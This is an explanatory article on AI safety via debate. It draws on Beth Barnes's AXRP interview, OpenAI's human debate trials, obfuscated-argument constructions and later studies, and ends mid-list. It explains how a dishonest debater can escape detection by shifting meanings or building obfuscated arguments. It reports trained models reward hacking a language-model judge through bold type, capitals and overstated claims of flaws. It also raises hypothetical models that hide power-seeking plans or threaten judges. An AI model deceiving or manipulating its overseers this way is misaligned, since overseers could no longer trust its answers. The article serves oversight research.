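# Beth Barnes on debate experiments and imitative generalization (AXRP Episode 6)

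## What is the interview about, and what is AI safety via debate?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to train an AI system to answer truthfully when its trainers cannot check the answer. Two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question, a human judge who knows less than they do picks the better answer, and the training process rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. It relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which they said only experiments could settle. If the claim holds, a model that learns to win debates will learn to tell the truth.

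On 8 April 2021, the AI X-risk (existential risk) Research Podcast released an interview about AI safety via debate (AXRP, 2021). The host, Daniel Filan, spoke to Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI and previously research assistant to Shane Legg, chief scientist at DeepMind. Barnes had run trials in which people took the place of the debating models, but she told Filan she had stopped working on debate. She has since founded METR, which evaluates generative AI models, and is its chief executive, according to METR's page *Beth Barnes*.

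### Knowing what the model knows

Barnes takes her goal from Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 paper and had worked with her at OpenAI, which he was leaving to start his own research organisation. He works on alignment, which he defined in a later AXRP episode (2021) as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". Barnes explains in the interview that his simplified target for an alignment technique is that the overseers should be able to learn everything the model knows.

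She gives two reasons this would be enough. First, a model that is deceiving its overseers knows that it is, so overseers who can access all its knowledge can find out by asking. Second, she makes what she calls a strategy-stealing argument that if a model could use some knowledge to advance its own goals, people could also use that knowledge to stay in control and flourish. She is less sure that the target is necessary and hopes it isn't, though she finds it "kind of a scary position" to face a model that knows many things it doesn't reveal.

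Asking a deceptive model whether it is deceptive doesn't help, because it will say no. Debate is meant to give a second copy of the model an incentive to expose the first. Barnes imagines one copy proposing a plan and describing its good consequences. The other copy objects that the plan's real purpose is a consequence the first copy left out: the model ends up with a great deal of power. If the critic can support this claim, the judge rates the plan lower, and training pushes the model away from proposing such plans. If the critic can't, and the plan otherwise looks good, the judge accepts it.

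All of this concerns harm that a model does knowingly. Barnes says debate will not help with a robot that walks off a cliff because it does not know what cliffs are, since there is no hidden knowledge to bring out. Irving and colleagues similarly left safe exploration and robustness to unfamiliar situations to other methods. They also warned that the training process could be unsafe even if the model it produced was aligned.

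### From HCH to debate

Barnes introduces debate by way of two older ideas of Christiano's, and uses one example for all three: where should I go on holiday?

HCH is a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". It is a thought experiment that treats a good answer as the one a person would give after thinking for much longer and with far more help. In it, you can pass subquestions to copies of yourself, who can pass on subquestions of their own, and so on without limit. If the question is where to go on holiday, one copy looks up the price of flights, another finds out which places have the climate you like, and a third checks travel restrictions and whether your passport is ready. The answers come back up the tree and you combine them. Each person in the tree does a small job and tries to give a good answer, so the hope is that people can trust the answers the whole tree gives. Barnes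 claims this but does not argue for it in the interview. The tree also depends on people splitting questions up, because if everyone passed the holiday question on unchanged, nobody would answer it.

Nobody can assemble endless copies of a person, so iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a plan for training a model that behaves as the tree would. It starts with plain imitation of a person and then alternates between amplification and distillation:

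1. A person does a range of small tasks, and a model learns to imitate them.
2. The person takes on harder tasks and hands parts of them to that model. This is amplification, since the model extends what the person can do.
3. A new model learns to imitate the person and the first model working as a team. This is distillation. The new model now imitates a tree two levels deep.
4. The person works with the new model, another model learns to imitate that team, and the tree being imitated grows deeper with every repetition.

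Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares it to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that improved by learning to predict the results of its own slower search. The summary also lists the large assumptions IDA depends on: neither step may introduce aims that the person does not share, and at least some people must be able to solve arbitrarily hard problems by delegating to helpers. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) showed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that the method can learn complex behaviour efficiently. Their experiments used algorithmic environments, so the results don't show how well people can break up a question such as the holiday one.

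Debate uses the same kind of tree but covers far less of it. In Irving and colleagues' version, one debater, Alice, answers "Alaska" and the other, Bob, answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that Bali is out because the passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind, and nobody lists the beaches, temperatures and fares. A debater who changes the subject loses. If Alice had answered "Bali" with "Hawaii", she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska.

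The judge doesn't need to check the whole argument, because the opponent chooses which part to examine. Barnes describes one debater as having an argument tree in its head, which consists of a claim, the subclaims that support it, and so on down to claims a person can check. The opponent moves down the tree looking for a flaw, and will go straight to one if it knows where it is. So if the claim at the bottom of the opponent's path turns out to be sound, the judge also has some evidence that the unvisited branches are sound. If every claim rests on three others and the tree has ten levels, it contains 29,524 claims, and a debate passes through ten of them.

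### How the training would work

The inference in the last paragraph depends on how good the opponent is at finding flaws. Barnes says explicitly that a single transcript gives no particular reason to believe the winning answer, because the loser may have missed the objection that mattered. The judge's verdict is a training signal. Over many debates, a model that makes false claims should lose to copies of itself that have learnt to find the flaws, so a model that survives this training should give correct answers. After training, the model can give its opening answer without a debate.

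Having a model debate itself keeps the two sides evenly matched. Otherwise, a much stronger debater might tell lies that the weaker one could not refute. Barnes first became interested in debate because of this even match. She told Filan that if people cannot slightly favour the truth when two equal opponents argue before them, it is hard to see what else would work.

A developer could start with an untrained model that learns about the world only from judges' verdicts. Barnes thinks this would be inefficient, though everything the model learned would come from the right signal. Alternatively, the developer could start with a language model such as GPT-3, which already contains a lot of knowledge, and use debate to draw out that knowledge. Either way, people could not judge every debate, so a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their verdicts and replaces them most of the time.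 Predicting how a person would judge a short piece of an argument should be easier than answering the original question. As the debates improved, the developers would need new human verdicts to keep the reward model accurate.

Training of this sort might not stabilize. Irving and colleagues described a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a copy that has started lying again. They knew of no theory that rules this out, but pointed to the success of self-play in games such as Go and chess.

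### The argument from complexity theory

The 2018 paper gives a mathematical argument for why a weak judge might be able to supervise much stronger debaters. It replaces the human judge with a simple computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of a manageable calculation.

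Working alone, the program can settle only the questions it can work out for itself, a class called P. If one debater may offer it a piece of evidence, it can settle the questions whose answers are easy to check once someone has found them, a class called NP. Let an opponent reply to the evidence and the reach grows again, and it keeps growing with each further round. When the number of rounds may itself grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate answers questions of the form

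∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here q is the question and the x's are the debaters' statements in turn. The formula means that there is an opening statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on, after which H says yes. By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE can be written in this form. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, however long the calculation takes. So for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in debate gives the right answer.

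Counting prime numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a range of about 10³⁰ numbers, too many for any judge to go through. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, Bob picks again, and after a hundred rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check the sums and test whether that one number is prime.

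Irving and colleagues call such results "analogies only". The judge in the theorem is limited but never makes a mistake, unlike any human judge. The debaters have unlimited computing power, an assumption that Barnes calls totally unreasonable and that later became central to her doubts about the method. Still, the theorem shows that a judge's weakness need not, in principle, limit what debate can achieve.

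The paper's one experiment is much more modest. Two programs debated which digit an image showed, and a neural network that saw only the few pixels they revealed acted as judge. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images. The liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it; without that rule, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time. The result gives some support to the idea that honesty has an advantage, though sentences, unlike revealed pixels, can be false or ambiguous.

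### Is debate something to use, or a way to study IDA?

Late in the interview, Barnes says she does not really expect anyone to train AI systems by debate, and she thinks Christiano does not either. She expects the eventual method to look more like amplification. She considers debate worth studying because it is easier to think about and people can try it out. Simulating an HCH tree with 30 nodes takes 30 people, since nobody in the tree is supposed to see the whole problem, while a debate over the same tree takes two debaters and a judge. She thinks the findings also apply to IDA, because a dishonest strategy that wins in debate corresponds to a problem that IDA might have. If no dishonest strategy can win or force a draw, she thinks IDA should work too.

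There is good reason to think the two are related, since PSPACE can be defined through adversarial games, which debate matches, or through recursion, which amplification matches. But the second half of Barnes's inference looks too strong. Irving and colleagues pointed out that ordinary amplification relies on people to think of the right subquestions, whereas in debate a trained opponent finds the weak point. If good subquestions are too hard for a person to think of, debate could succeed where IDA fails, unless the developers also trained the questioner adversarially. Barnes says she sometimes worries that she plays "too fast and loose" with these analogies.

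Barnes credits Geoffrey Irving with inventing debate, which he came to while trying to understand amplification. She says he is more inclined than she is to think that developers will use something like debate itself. His later work is consistent with this. In 2022, AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* presented three of his projects as steps towards making debate happen: getting language models to find flaws in themselves, to support their claims with citations, and to judge how uncertain they should be about an answer.

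### Two kinds of knowledge

Everything so far assumes that a model can break its reasons into smaller ones until a person can check them. Much knowledge can be broken down this way, as in the passport dispute or a calculation in physics.

Other knowledge consists of patterns learned from data. Barnes describes it as a heuristic that worked on all the training data the model has seen and seems reasonable in advance. For example, a model that has read a million hotel reviews might predict from the wording of an advertisement that a guest will be disappointed. The prediction may well be right, but the model has no chain of reasons to offer for it, only the reviews themselves. To check the prediction in a debate, the judge would need some way to go back through the reviews, and the same would be true for every such claim. Barnes thinks debate is at best extremely inefficient at bringing out such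 knowledge. Christiano proposed imitative generalization to fill this gap. Barnes found it plausible that the two approaches together would cover every way of knowing things, but said she was "not that confident".

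## What happened when people played the debate game?

In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving ran debates at OpenAI with people as both debaters and judges. The debaters understood the question well, but the judge did not. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer with whatever tricks the rules allowed. *Writeup* set a target for judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, taking at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

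The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and melts into that same amount. The team wanted questions that careful judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, with no single decisive argument for the answer. They had trouble with a question about slinkies, because videos showed what happens but nobody on the team could explain why.

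### From crowd workers to internal trials

In the AXRP interview, Barnes says the judges came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and knew little physics. Her account combines several stages of the experiments. At first, debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The team planned to show the transcripts to many Mechanical Turk workers and compare their verdicts with two baselines: how well judges did with no help, and how well they did after reading one explanation of either the right or the wrong answer.

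The workers rushed, so the team tried better judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team concluded that the rules were at fault and switched mostly to internal trials. They would run a debate, work out how the dishonest debater had avoided being caught, change the rules and try again.

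The second write-up, *Debate update* (December 2020), describes another attempt to use outside judges. Barnes and Christiano report that workers from Positly, a recruitment service for online studies, also gave poor verdicts, at least partly because of inattention or weak critical reasoning. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition ensured that the debate questions would still be hard for them.

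Neither write-up gives an overall accuracy, so readers can't tell how close the debates came to 90%. The write-ups describe ways a dishonest debater could win and the rule the team adopted in response to each. They are better evidence that the problems exist than that the rules solved them, because a few debates can show that a trick works, but it takes many to show that a new rule has stopped it.

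### Closing the loopholes

The first problem was that the dishonest debater could evade questions, so in free text the honest debater often could not steer the argument towards a flaw. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a question of their own. Barnes doesn't think better reading comprehension would solve this. If two physicists each tell you that the other has made a mistake, and you know nothing about the subject, you can't tell which mistake to look into, although the debaters can.

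The team therefore introduced structured recursion. In each round, both debaters simultaneously write two to four supporting claims, in no more than 250 characters, and then object to parts of each other's argument. Each debater either concedes an objection or challenges it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The rules didn't specify who should choose the objection for the next round, and the team let the dishonest debater choose as a harsh test.

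Having both debaters write at the same time dealt with a related trick. A dishonest debater who went first could break the problem down in a misleading way, leaving the honest debater to attack that argument without ever making their own.

Recursion on single claims created a new loophole, since a debater could combine several true claims into a misleading argument. The honest debater then had no false claim to challenge. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question about the whole argument to every round, which was which overall answer was better given the answers provided in that round. The honest debater could choose to debate that question next and explain why the true claims did not support the conclusion.

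Judging whether claims were true proved awkward. For example, France has no king, so the claim that the king of France is bald could be false, or neither true nor false. The team instead began asking judges which of two answers to a question was better. This also allows for uncertainty, because a cautious answer can beat a confident one if its defender shows that the confidence is unjustified. The drawback is that the better answer may depend on what the person asking needs it for. Barnes accepts that this soon brings in the judge's preferences and ethics.

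A dishonest debater could also stall. If the rules picked a debater at random to choose the next subject, the dishonest one could keep returning to the same question, and the debate might never reach a claim the judge could check. Barnes says she was as worried about forced draws as about dishonest wins, because a method that keeps producing draws is unusable. Under the revised rules, a debater gives up a small part of their score to choose the next subject. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can do this several times, expose the flaw and win the points back, while a dishonest debater whose opponent has made no mistake finds no flaw and loses the points. The debate ends if neither debater wants to give up points.

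In the last of these changes, Barnes and Christiano replaced wins with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to the debater who states the true probability. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest debater says 99.99%, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time when the win goes to the more accurate forecast. On a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points on the honest one in each of the 98 cases out of 100 where the claim is true, but loses about 5.3 points in each of the other two, and so finishes nearly nine points behind.

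Scoring each claim separately still caused problems when the claims were connected. An honest debater might know that claims A and B can't both be true, but not know which is false. Giving each a 50% chance hides the conflict. The rules therefore let the debater give A a 50% chance and say that, if A is true, B has a 0% chance.

### The iceberg with two meanings

Ambiguous language was harder to deal with, and an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it shows why. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over the edge of the tub. The argument has two steps:

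1. The iceberg's displacement increases.
2. If the iceberg's displacement increases, the water spills over.

Suppose the ice weighs 90 kilograms. To float, it has to displace 90 litres of water. At first the bubble takes up 20 of the litres below the waterline and ice takes up the other 70. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice sinks until 90 litres of it are under water. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement has risen from 70 litres to 90, and step 1 is true. But the water level depends on the displacement of the ice and the air together, which stays at 90 litres. If "the iceberg" means both, step 2 is true and step 1 is false.

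So no single meaning of "the iceberg" makes both steps true, but the dishonest debater never has to defend both at once. They can say it means the ice when the honest debater challenges step 1, and the ice and the air when the honest debater challenges step 2. A judge who sees only one of these exchanges finds nothing wrong with it. The honest debater can try to explain the switch, but Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably within a couple of hundred characters, even with a concept as familiar as volume. They expected less familiar concepts to cause more trouble.

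Cross-examination prevents a debater from deciding later what a statement meant. The system saves a copy of the debater at each statement, and the opponent can question that copy. Here the honest debater asks whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. The copy hasn't seen the later rounds, so it doesn't know which step is under attack and can't pick the convenient answer. The honest debater challenges step 2 if the copy says "only the ice" and step 1 if it says "the ice and the air". If the copy answers at random, the honest debater asks several times and shows the judge the contradiction. The team hoped that refusing to answer would also count against the debater once the judge saw it.

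Barnes told Filan that she was most pleased with this rule, though she gave most of the credit to others. She had wanted debaters to commit in advance to every claim they might need, but there were too many for this to be possible. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who suggested questioning a version of the debater that lacked the later knowledge.

### Human stand-ins and a theoretical gain

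Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team devised substitutes. In one, which relied on good faith, the debaters told each other as much as possible about what they meant. If an answer in cross-examination was unexpected, they went back to the original statement, agreed on what it meant, and replayed the debate from there.

The other substitute used teams of two. In the December update's version, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answers the questions, which gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean. In an earlier, untested version, the challenger's teammate had to guess which of two answers came from the partner who had not seen the later rounds, and a correct guess won the debate. Readers of the first write-up noticed that under these rules a team that expected to lose should always challenge, since a blind guess succeeds half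 the time.

With real copies, cross-examination also expands the set of problems debate can solve in theory. The original result covered problems in PSPACE. Debate without cross-examination can't go further, because a computer could find the best strategy by trying every possible debate in turn, using only enough memory to hold one transcript. Cross-examination raises the limit to NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, even if the solution is exponentially long.

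A calculation with 2ⁿ steps shows where the extra power comes from. Its intermediate states are too large to describe in full to the judge, so the dishonest debater can claim a false result and describe the state at the halfway point only vaguely. The honest debater must then say which half contains the mistake. But some readings of the description fit the first half and others fit the second, perhaps exponentially many of each, and the dishonest debater can switch between them.

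A copy saved at the start can't do this, because it doesn't know which half is in dispute. If the copy gives consistent answers about each detail of each state, the honest debater can keep halving the calculation until a single false step remains, which is small enough for the judge to check. If its answers are inconsistent, the honest debater can quote them.

Like the PSPACE result, the proof assumes unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the honest debater can predict how the copy will answer. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that both players would stick to, and thought this might make training unstable. A dishonest debater would want to give answers that its own copies can match but its opponent, another copy of the same model, can't predict.

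### Does debate reward persuasion?

All these rules help an honest debater show the judge a flaw, but they are of little use if a model can win by manipulating the judge. When Filan raised this worry, Barnes agreed that it was a problem. She had once found debate unpromising, "given how dismal political debate is", but had come to think human debate was weak evidence because hardly anyone has tried to design its rules to favour the truth.

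She suggested several defences. Debaters could argue about whether a claim relied on a dubious persuasive technique. Monitors could watch for anything suspicious, and the rules could ban political appeals or particular kinds of rhetoric. Developers could also stop short of training for the most persuasive argument possible, since the most extreme arguments are the most likely to exploit some quirk of human psychology. Barnes thought most of the problems people think of first were fixable, but she was not confident that the method would be safe overall.

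A debater might also persuade the judge to ignore the instructions. Barnes compares this to American competitive debating, where some teams argue that the judges have a moral duty to vote for them, whatever the facts. She and Evan Hubinger had imagined a cruder version, in which a model tells the judge they will suffer horribly unless they pick its answer. She hoped that short statements and checks for suspicious persuasion would block such appeals. She did not want to forbid all talk of consequences, because people will want to ask models what they should do.

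The theory and the trials both assumed that judges follow their instructions as written, so both could look good while the method failed in practice. Barnes thought researchers needed to give more attention to how real people would behave, and the first write-up warns that rules that worked against human debaters might fail against better ones. When Filan asked how success with people could justify training powerful systems this way, she said she did not expect strong assurance. She thought the most likely conclusion was "we can't do any better", which is weaker than a reason to trust the method.

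### What later experiments found

Later researchers mostly asked whether debate works better than simpler forms of help. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one expert argues for an answer that may be right or wrong and the judge can ask questions. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from 2024, describes an experiment with members of New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a story that the judges had not. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues then got similar results with language models as debaters, and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

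The gains were less consistent in other studies. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), surveying earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report that short debates in 2022 did not help judges. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2024 that when debaters could see no text that the judge couldn't, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to win debates and found that judges became more accurate, which earlier training work had failed to show. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested AI judges on code, logic and mathematics and found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

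In 2025, Barnes argued for a more demanding test in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a proposal for new debate rules by Brown-Cohen and Irving. She wanted experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply, and to test whether those judges reach the correct answer "with very high reliability". She said that beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving replied that a high standard like this had set Barnes's experiments apart from some later ones.

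Recent results with human judges fall well short of that standard. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 participants on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Individual judges chose the correct one of two statements 41.3% of the time before reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and 57.6% of the time afterwards, compared with 50% for guessing. This improvement was significant, while consultancy brought no significant improvement. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. The judges were lay people reading short debates without cross-examination, so the result doesn't show how Barnes's full rules would perform.

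In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) directly tested the worry about persuasion. Each of 369 people read one debate about a detective story and picked the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: padding, jargon, a logical fallacy, or repetition of its opening information to anchor the judge. On average, the tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Speaking order mattered more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the correct answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which supports the earlier decision to have debaters write simultaneously.

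The experiment only partly tested Barnes's defences. Liu and colleagues rewrote the speeches of the side that used the trick but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to point out the trick. Doing so might have helped, since the judges who later identified the manipulative side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges.

None of these human experiments trained a model on the verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report on work at Google DeepMind that did, using a language model as judge. One debater, Alice, solved a competition mathematics problem, and the other, Bob, criticised her solution. When Alice was trained alone for comparison, the judge's scores kept rising, but her real accuracy rose briefly and then fell because she had learned to fool the judge. With Bob present, her accuracy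 levelled off at a higher peak. Debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the correct answers.

Bob learned to manipulate the judge too. He found real mistakes, but he also wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Carro and colleagues cite another training experiment from 2026, by Wells and colleagues, in which answers in mathematics also improved and the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

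Brown-Cohen and Kenton do not mind if Bob lies, since they keep only Alice's first answer after training. His attacks just need to make that answer more accurate. In preliminary runs with no limit on what he could show the judge, his attacks instead made Alice's accuracy collapse. A prompt in the paper of the same title (2026) caps each visible response at 150 words. This gives some support to Barnes's hope that short statements would limit manipulation, at least with an AI judge. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that such a limit may also stop Bob from explaining a real mistake, so the judge may miss subtle flaws in Alice's solutions.

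## What are obfuscated arguments, and can debate be designed to handle them?

The rules in the last section help an honest debater who knows where the flaw in an argument is, but in one trial the honest debater didn't know. Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further. She was confident that, without friction, both squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue for the wrong answer from the Bernoulli principle, which says that a fluid's pressure is lower where it flows faster. The principle seemed to imply that one pipe had a higher pressure and so should squirt water further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't point to the step that failed.

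A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it is simpler. Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on that preference, because a judge in a debate should not have to weigh two large arguments as wholes. They called this difficulty the long computation problem and left it unsolved in their first write-up.

They also described how it could arise in counting. Suppose the debaters can count exactly over short ranges but can only estimate over long ones, and the dishonest debater overstates a total by 1,000. When asked for the count in each half of the range, the dishonest debater takes the estimates and spreads the excess evenly, so each half is about 500 too high. The honest debater can't tell which half is wrong and has to guess. After ten rounds, the expected excess is about one. If the estimates are good enough and many rounds remain, the debate will probably end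 on a count that is exactly right. In the prime-counting example from the 2018 paper, Bob could always identify a false count only because he had unlimited computing power.

### One false step in a thousand

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that a dishonest debater can often create this situation deliberately. In what they called an obfuscated argument, both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument is large, only a few of its steps are flawed, and neither debater knows which. Irving and others had warned years earlier that the best play in a debate might require more computation than any real debater could manage. Barnes and Christiano added that people arguing in ordinary language could often cause this problem.

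The dishonest debater starts with a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The dishonest debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies their answer, then defends both claims in the same way.

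Barnes and Christiano show how this works in formal logic. Let F be the false conclusion. The expression X ⇒ Y means "if X, then Y", and it is false only when X is true and Y is false. The dishonest debater picks a claim A that is 50% likely to be true, and defends F with A and A ⇒ F. They then pick two more such claims, B and C, unrelated to A or to each other. They defend A with

B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

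and they defend A ⇒ F with

C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F).

Exactly one of these four claims is false, whichever of A, B and C are true:

| If A is | and | the false claim is |
|---|---|---|
| true | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| true | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| false | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| false | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

In the top row, A is true and F is false, so A ⇒ F is false. Since C is true, C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) is also false. The other three claims hold. Each row has a 25% chance of being the actual one.

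The dishonest debater can split any claim X in the same way, into D ⇒ X and (D ⇒ X) ⇒ X, where D is a fresh claim with a 50% chance of being true. Both parts are true if X is true, but if X is false, exactly one part is false, and which one depends on D. Each level therefore doubles the number of claims at the bottom without adding another false one. At depth 10, only one of the 1,024 claims is false. An honest debater who knows that the original claim is false, but knows nothing about the claims used to split it, can only choose branches at random and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false claim. Otherwise, the judge finds a true claim at the bottom and rewards the dishonest debater.

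### Why a judge can't simply distrust long arguments

The natural remedy, marking down any long argument that fails if a single step fails, could also penalize honest arguments with the same structure. An expert may reach an answer quickly by using concepts and instincts that a layperson lacks, but must then convince the judge without those shortcuts.

Barnes and Christiano drew partial argument trees for honest answers to their physics questions. With less than half of each tree filled in, there were already around 30 claims. At the bottom of the trees, the two sides' probabilities never differed by more than about 100% against 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater on these claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Even 99% confidence may not be enough. If 30 independent steps all have to hold and each is 99% certain,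 the chance that they all hold is only 74%.

Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge hears one debater say that a long argument is probably sound and the other say that it contains a mistake they can't find. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, and so will almost every step in the obfuscated one. The judge could tell them apart by checking enough steps, but a developer who could check that many wouldn't need a debate. They could have the debaters write out their whole arguments and run a checker over them.

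Suppose, for example, that two debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes, is prime. The honest debater uses a standard test to show that it isn't, and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater says that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to say which. The dishonest debater can then say that the proof also has a mistake somewhere, without saying where.

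The example depends on factoring being hard. In September 2026 Eric Lu factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits according to Cook's *New RSA number factored*. Scientific American described RSA-260 as tiny compared with the numbers used in modern cryptography.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The proof is short, and the honest debater could convince the judge that finding a mistake in it would be far easier than factoring the number. The opponent's failure to find one would then be evidence that the proof is correct.

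Barnes told AXRP that an obfuscated argument about mechanics might look "a bit fishy" to her, because she expects arguments from energy to be simpler. In quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. An expert who had worked through many similar problems might still be suspicious, but debate is bad at conveying knowledge that rests only on experience.

### What the problem costs in theory

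Debaters with unlimited computing power could support correct answers to any problem in PSPACE, and cross-examination extended this to NEXP. Barnes and Christiano say that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, judges can trust only conclusions in MA.

MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin is powerful but untrustworthy, and sends Arthur a proof of polynomial length. Arthur checks it in polynomial time and may flip coins to decide what to check. A problem is in MA if, when the answer is yes, some proof will very probably convince Arthur, and when the answer is no, he will very probably reject whatever proof Merlin sends. MA is a version of NP in which the checker can use randomness.

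In a debate, an opponent who doesn't know where the flaw is can do no better than choose at random which part of the argument to challenge. The debate then amounts to one debater presenting an argument while the judge checks random parts of it. That works if the argument is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough that it can be wrong only if many of its steps are wrong.

Barnes told AXRP that the proofs had become "a bit of a headache" and that she wasn't sure they were all right. The equivalence is fairly straightforward when every claim needs all of its subclaims to be true. But some claims need only one true subclaim, and when an argument mixes the two kinds, it is less clear what simple procedure the debate is equivalent to.

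Replacing debate with IDA would not remove the difficulty, because IDA has a similar problem. According to a comment under Barnes and Christiano's post, someone could break a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. The resulting tree may then produce a wrong answer while looking just like a tree that produces a right one, and people couldn't always tell the two apart without unpacking the whole tree.

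### How strong was the evidence?

Barnes and Christiano wrote that, as far as they could tell, it was possible to construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. Barnes was more guarded in the interview a few months later. She said her group had come up with a number of them, "eyeballed them" and decided that a practised debater could probably produce them in general. She was pessimistic herself, but said the group had not shown this in a way that should convince other people.

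Barnes wanted someone to test whether people can tell an obfuscated breakdown of a question from an honest one. But she warned that it would not be very reassuring if people failed to produce convincing obfuscated arguments, because people don't normally argue this way and models trained to win debates might become very good at it.

Irving commented in 2025, under his post with Brown-Cohen, that later experiments on scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check) had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". The worry therefore still rests largely on the constructions and on the experience of a few people in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) goes further, stating that obfuscation "emerged naturally in prior empirical work", which suggests that some training would tend to produce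 it. The paper cites only the 2020 post for this, and Barnes herself made a weaker claim.

### Letting the opponent be uncertain

One way to avoid the problem is to stop choosing a single path through the argument. In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. But debaters must write out the full argument in steps a person could judge. To defend a large change to some software, for instance, a model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

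Prover-estimator debate, first published in June 2025, keeps the single path but changes what the opponent has to do. Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, doesn't need to find her mistake, only to say how likely each of her claims is to be true. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' current version, the debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes.
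2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The system works out what Bob's new probabilities imply about the claim and compares the result with his earlier figure. Alice gains the difference if she predicted its direction correctly and loses it if she predicted the opposite.
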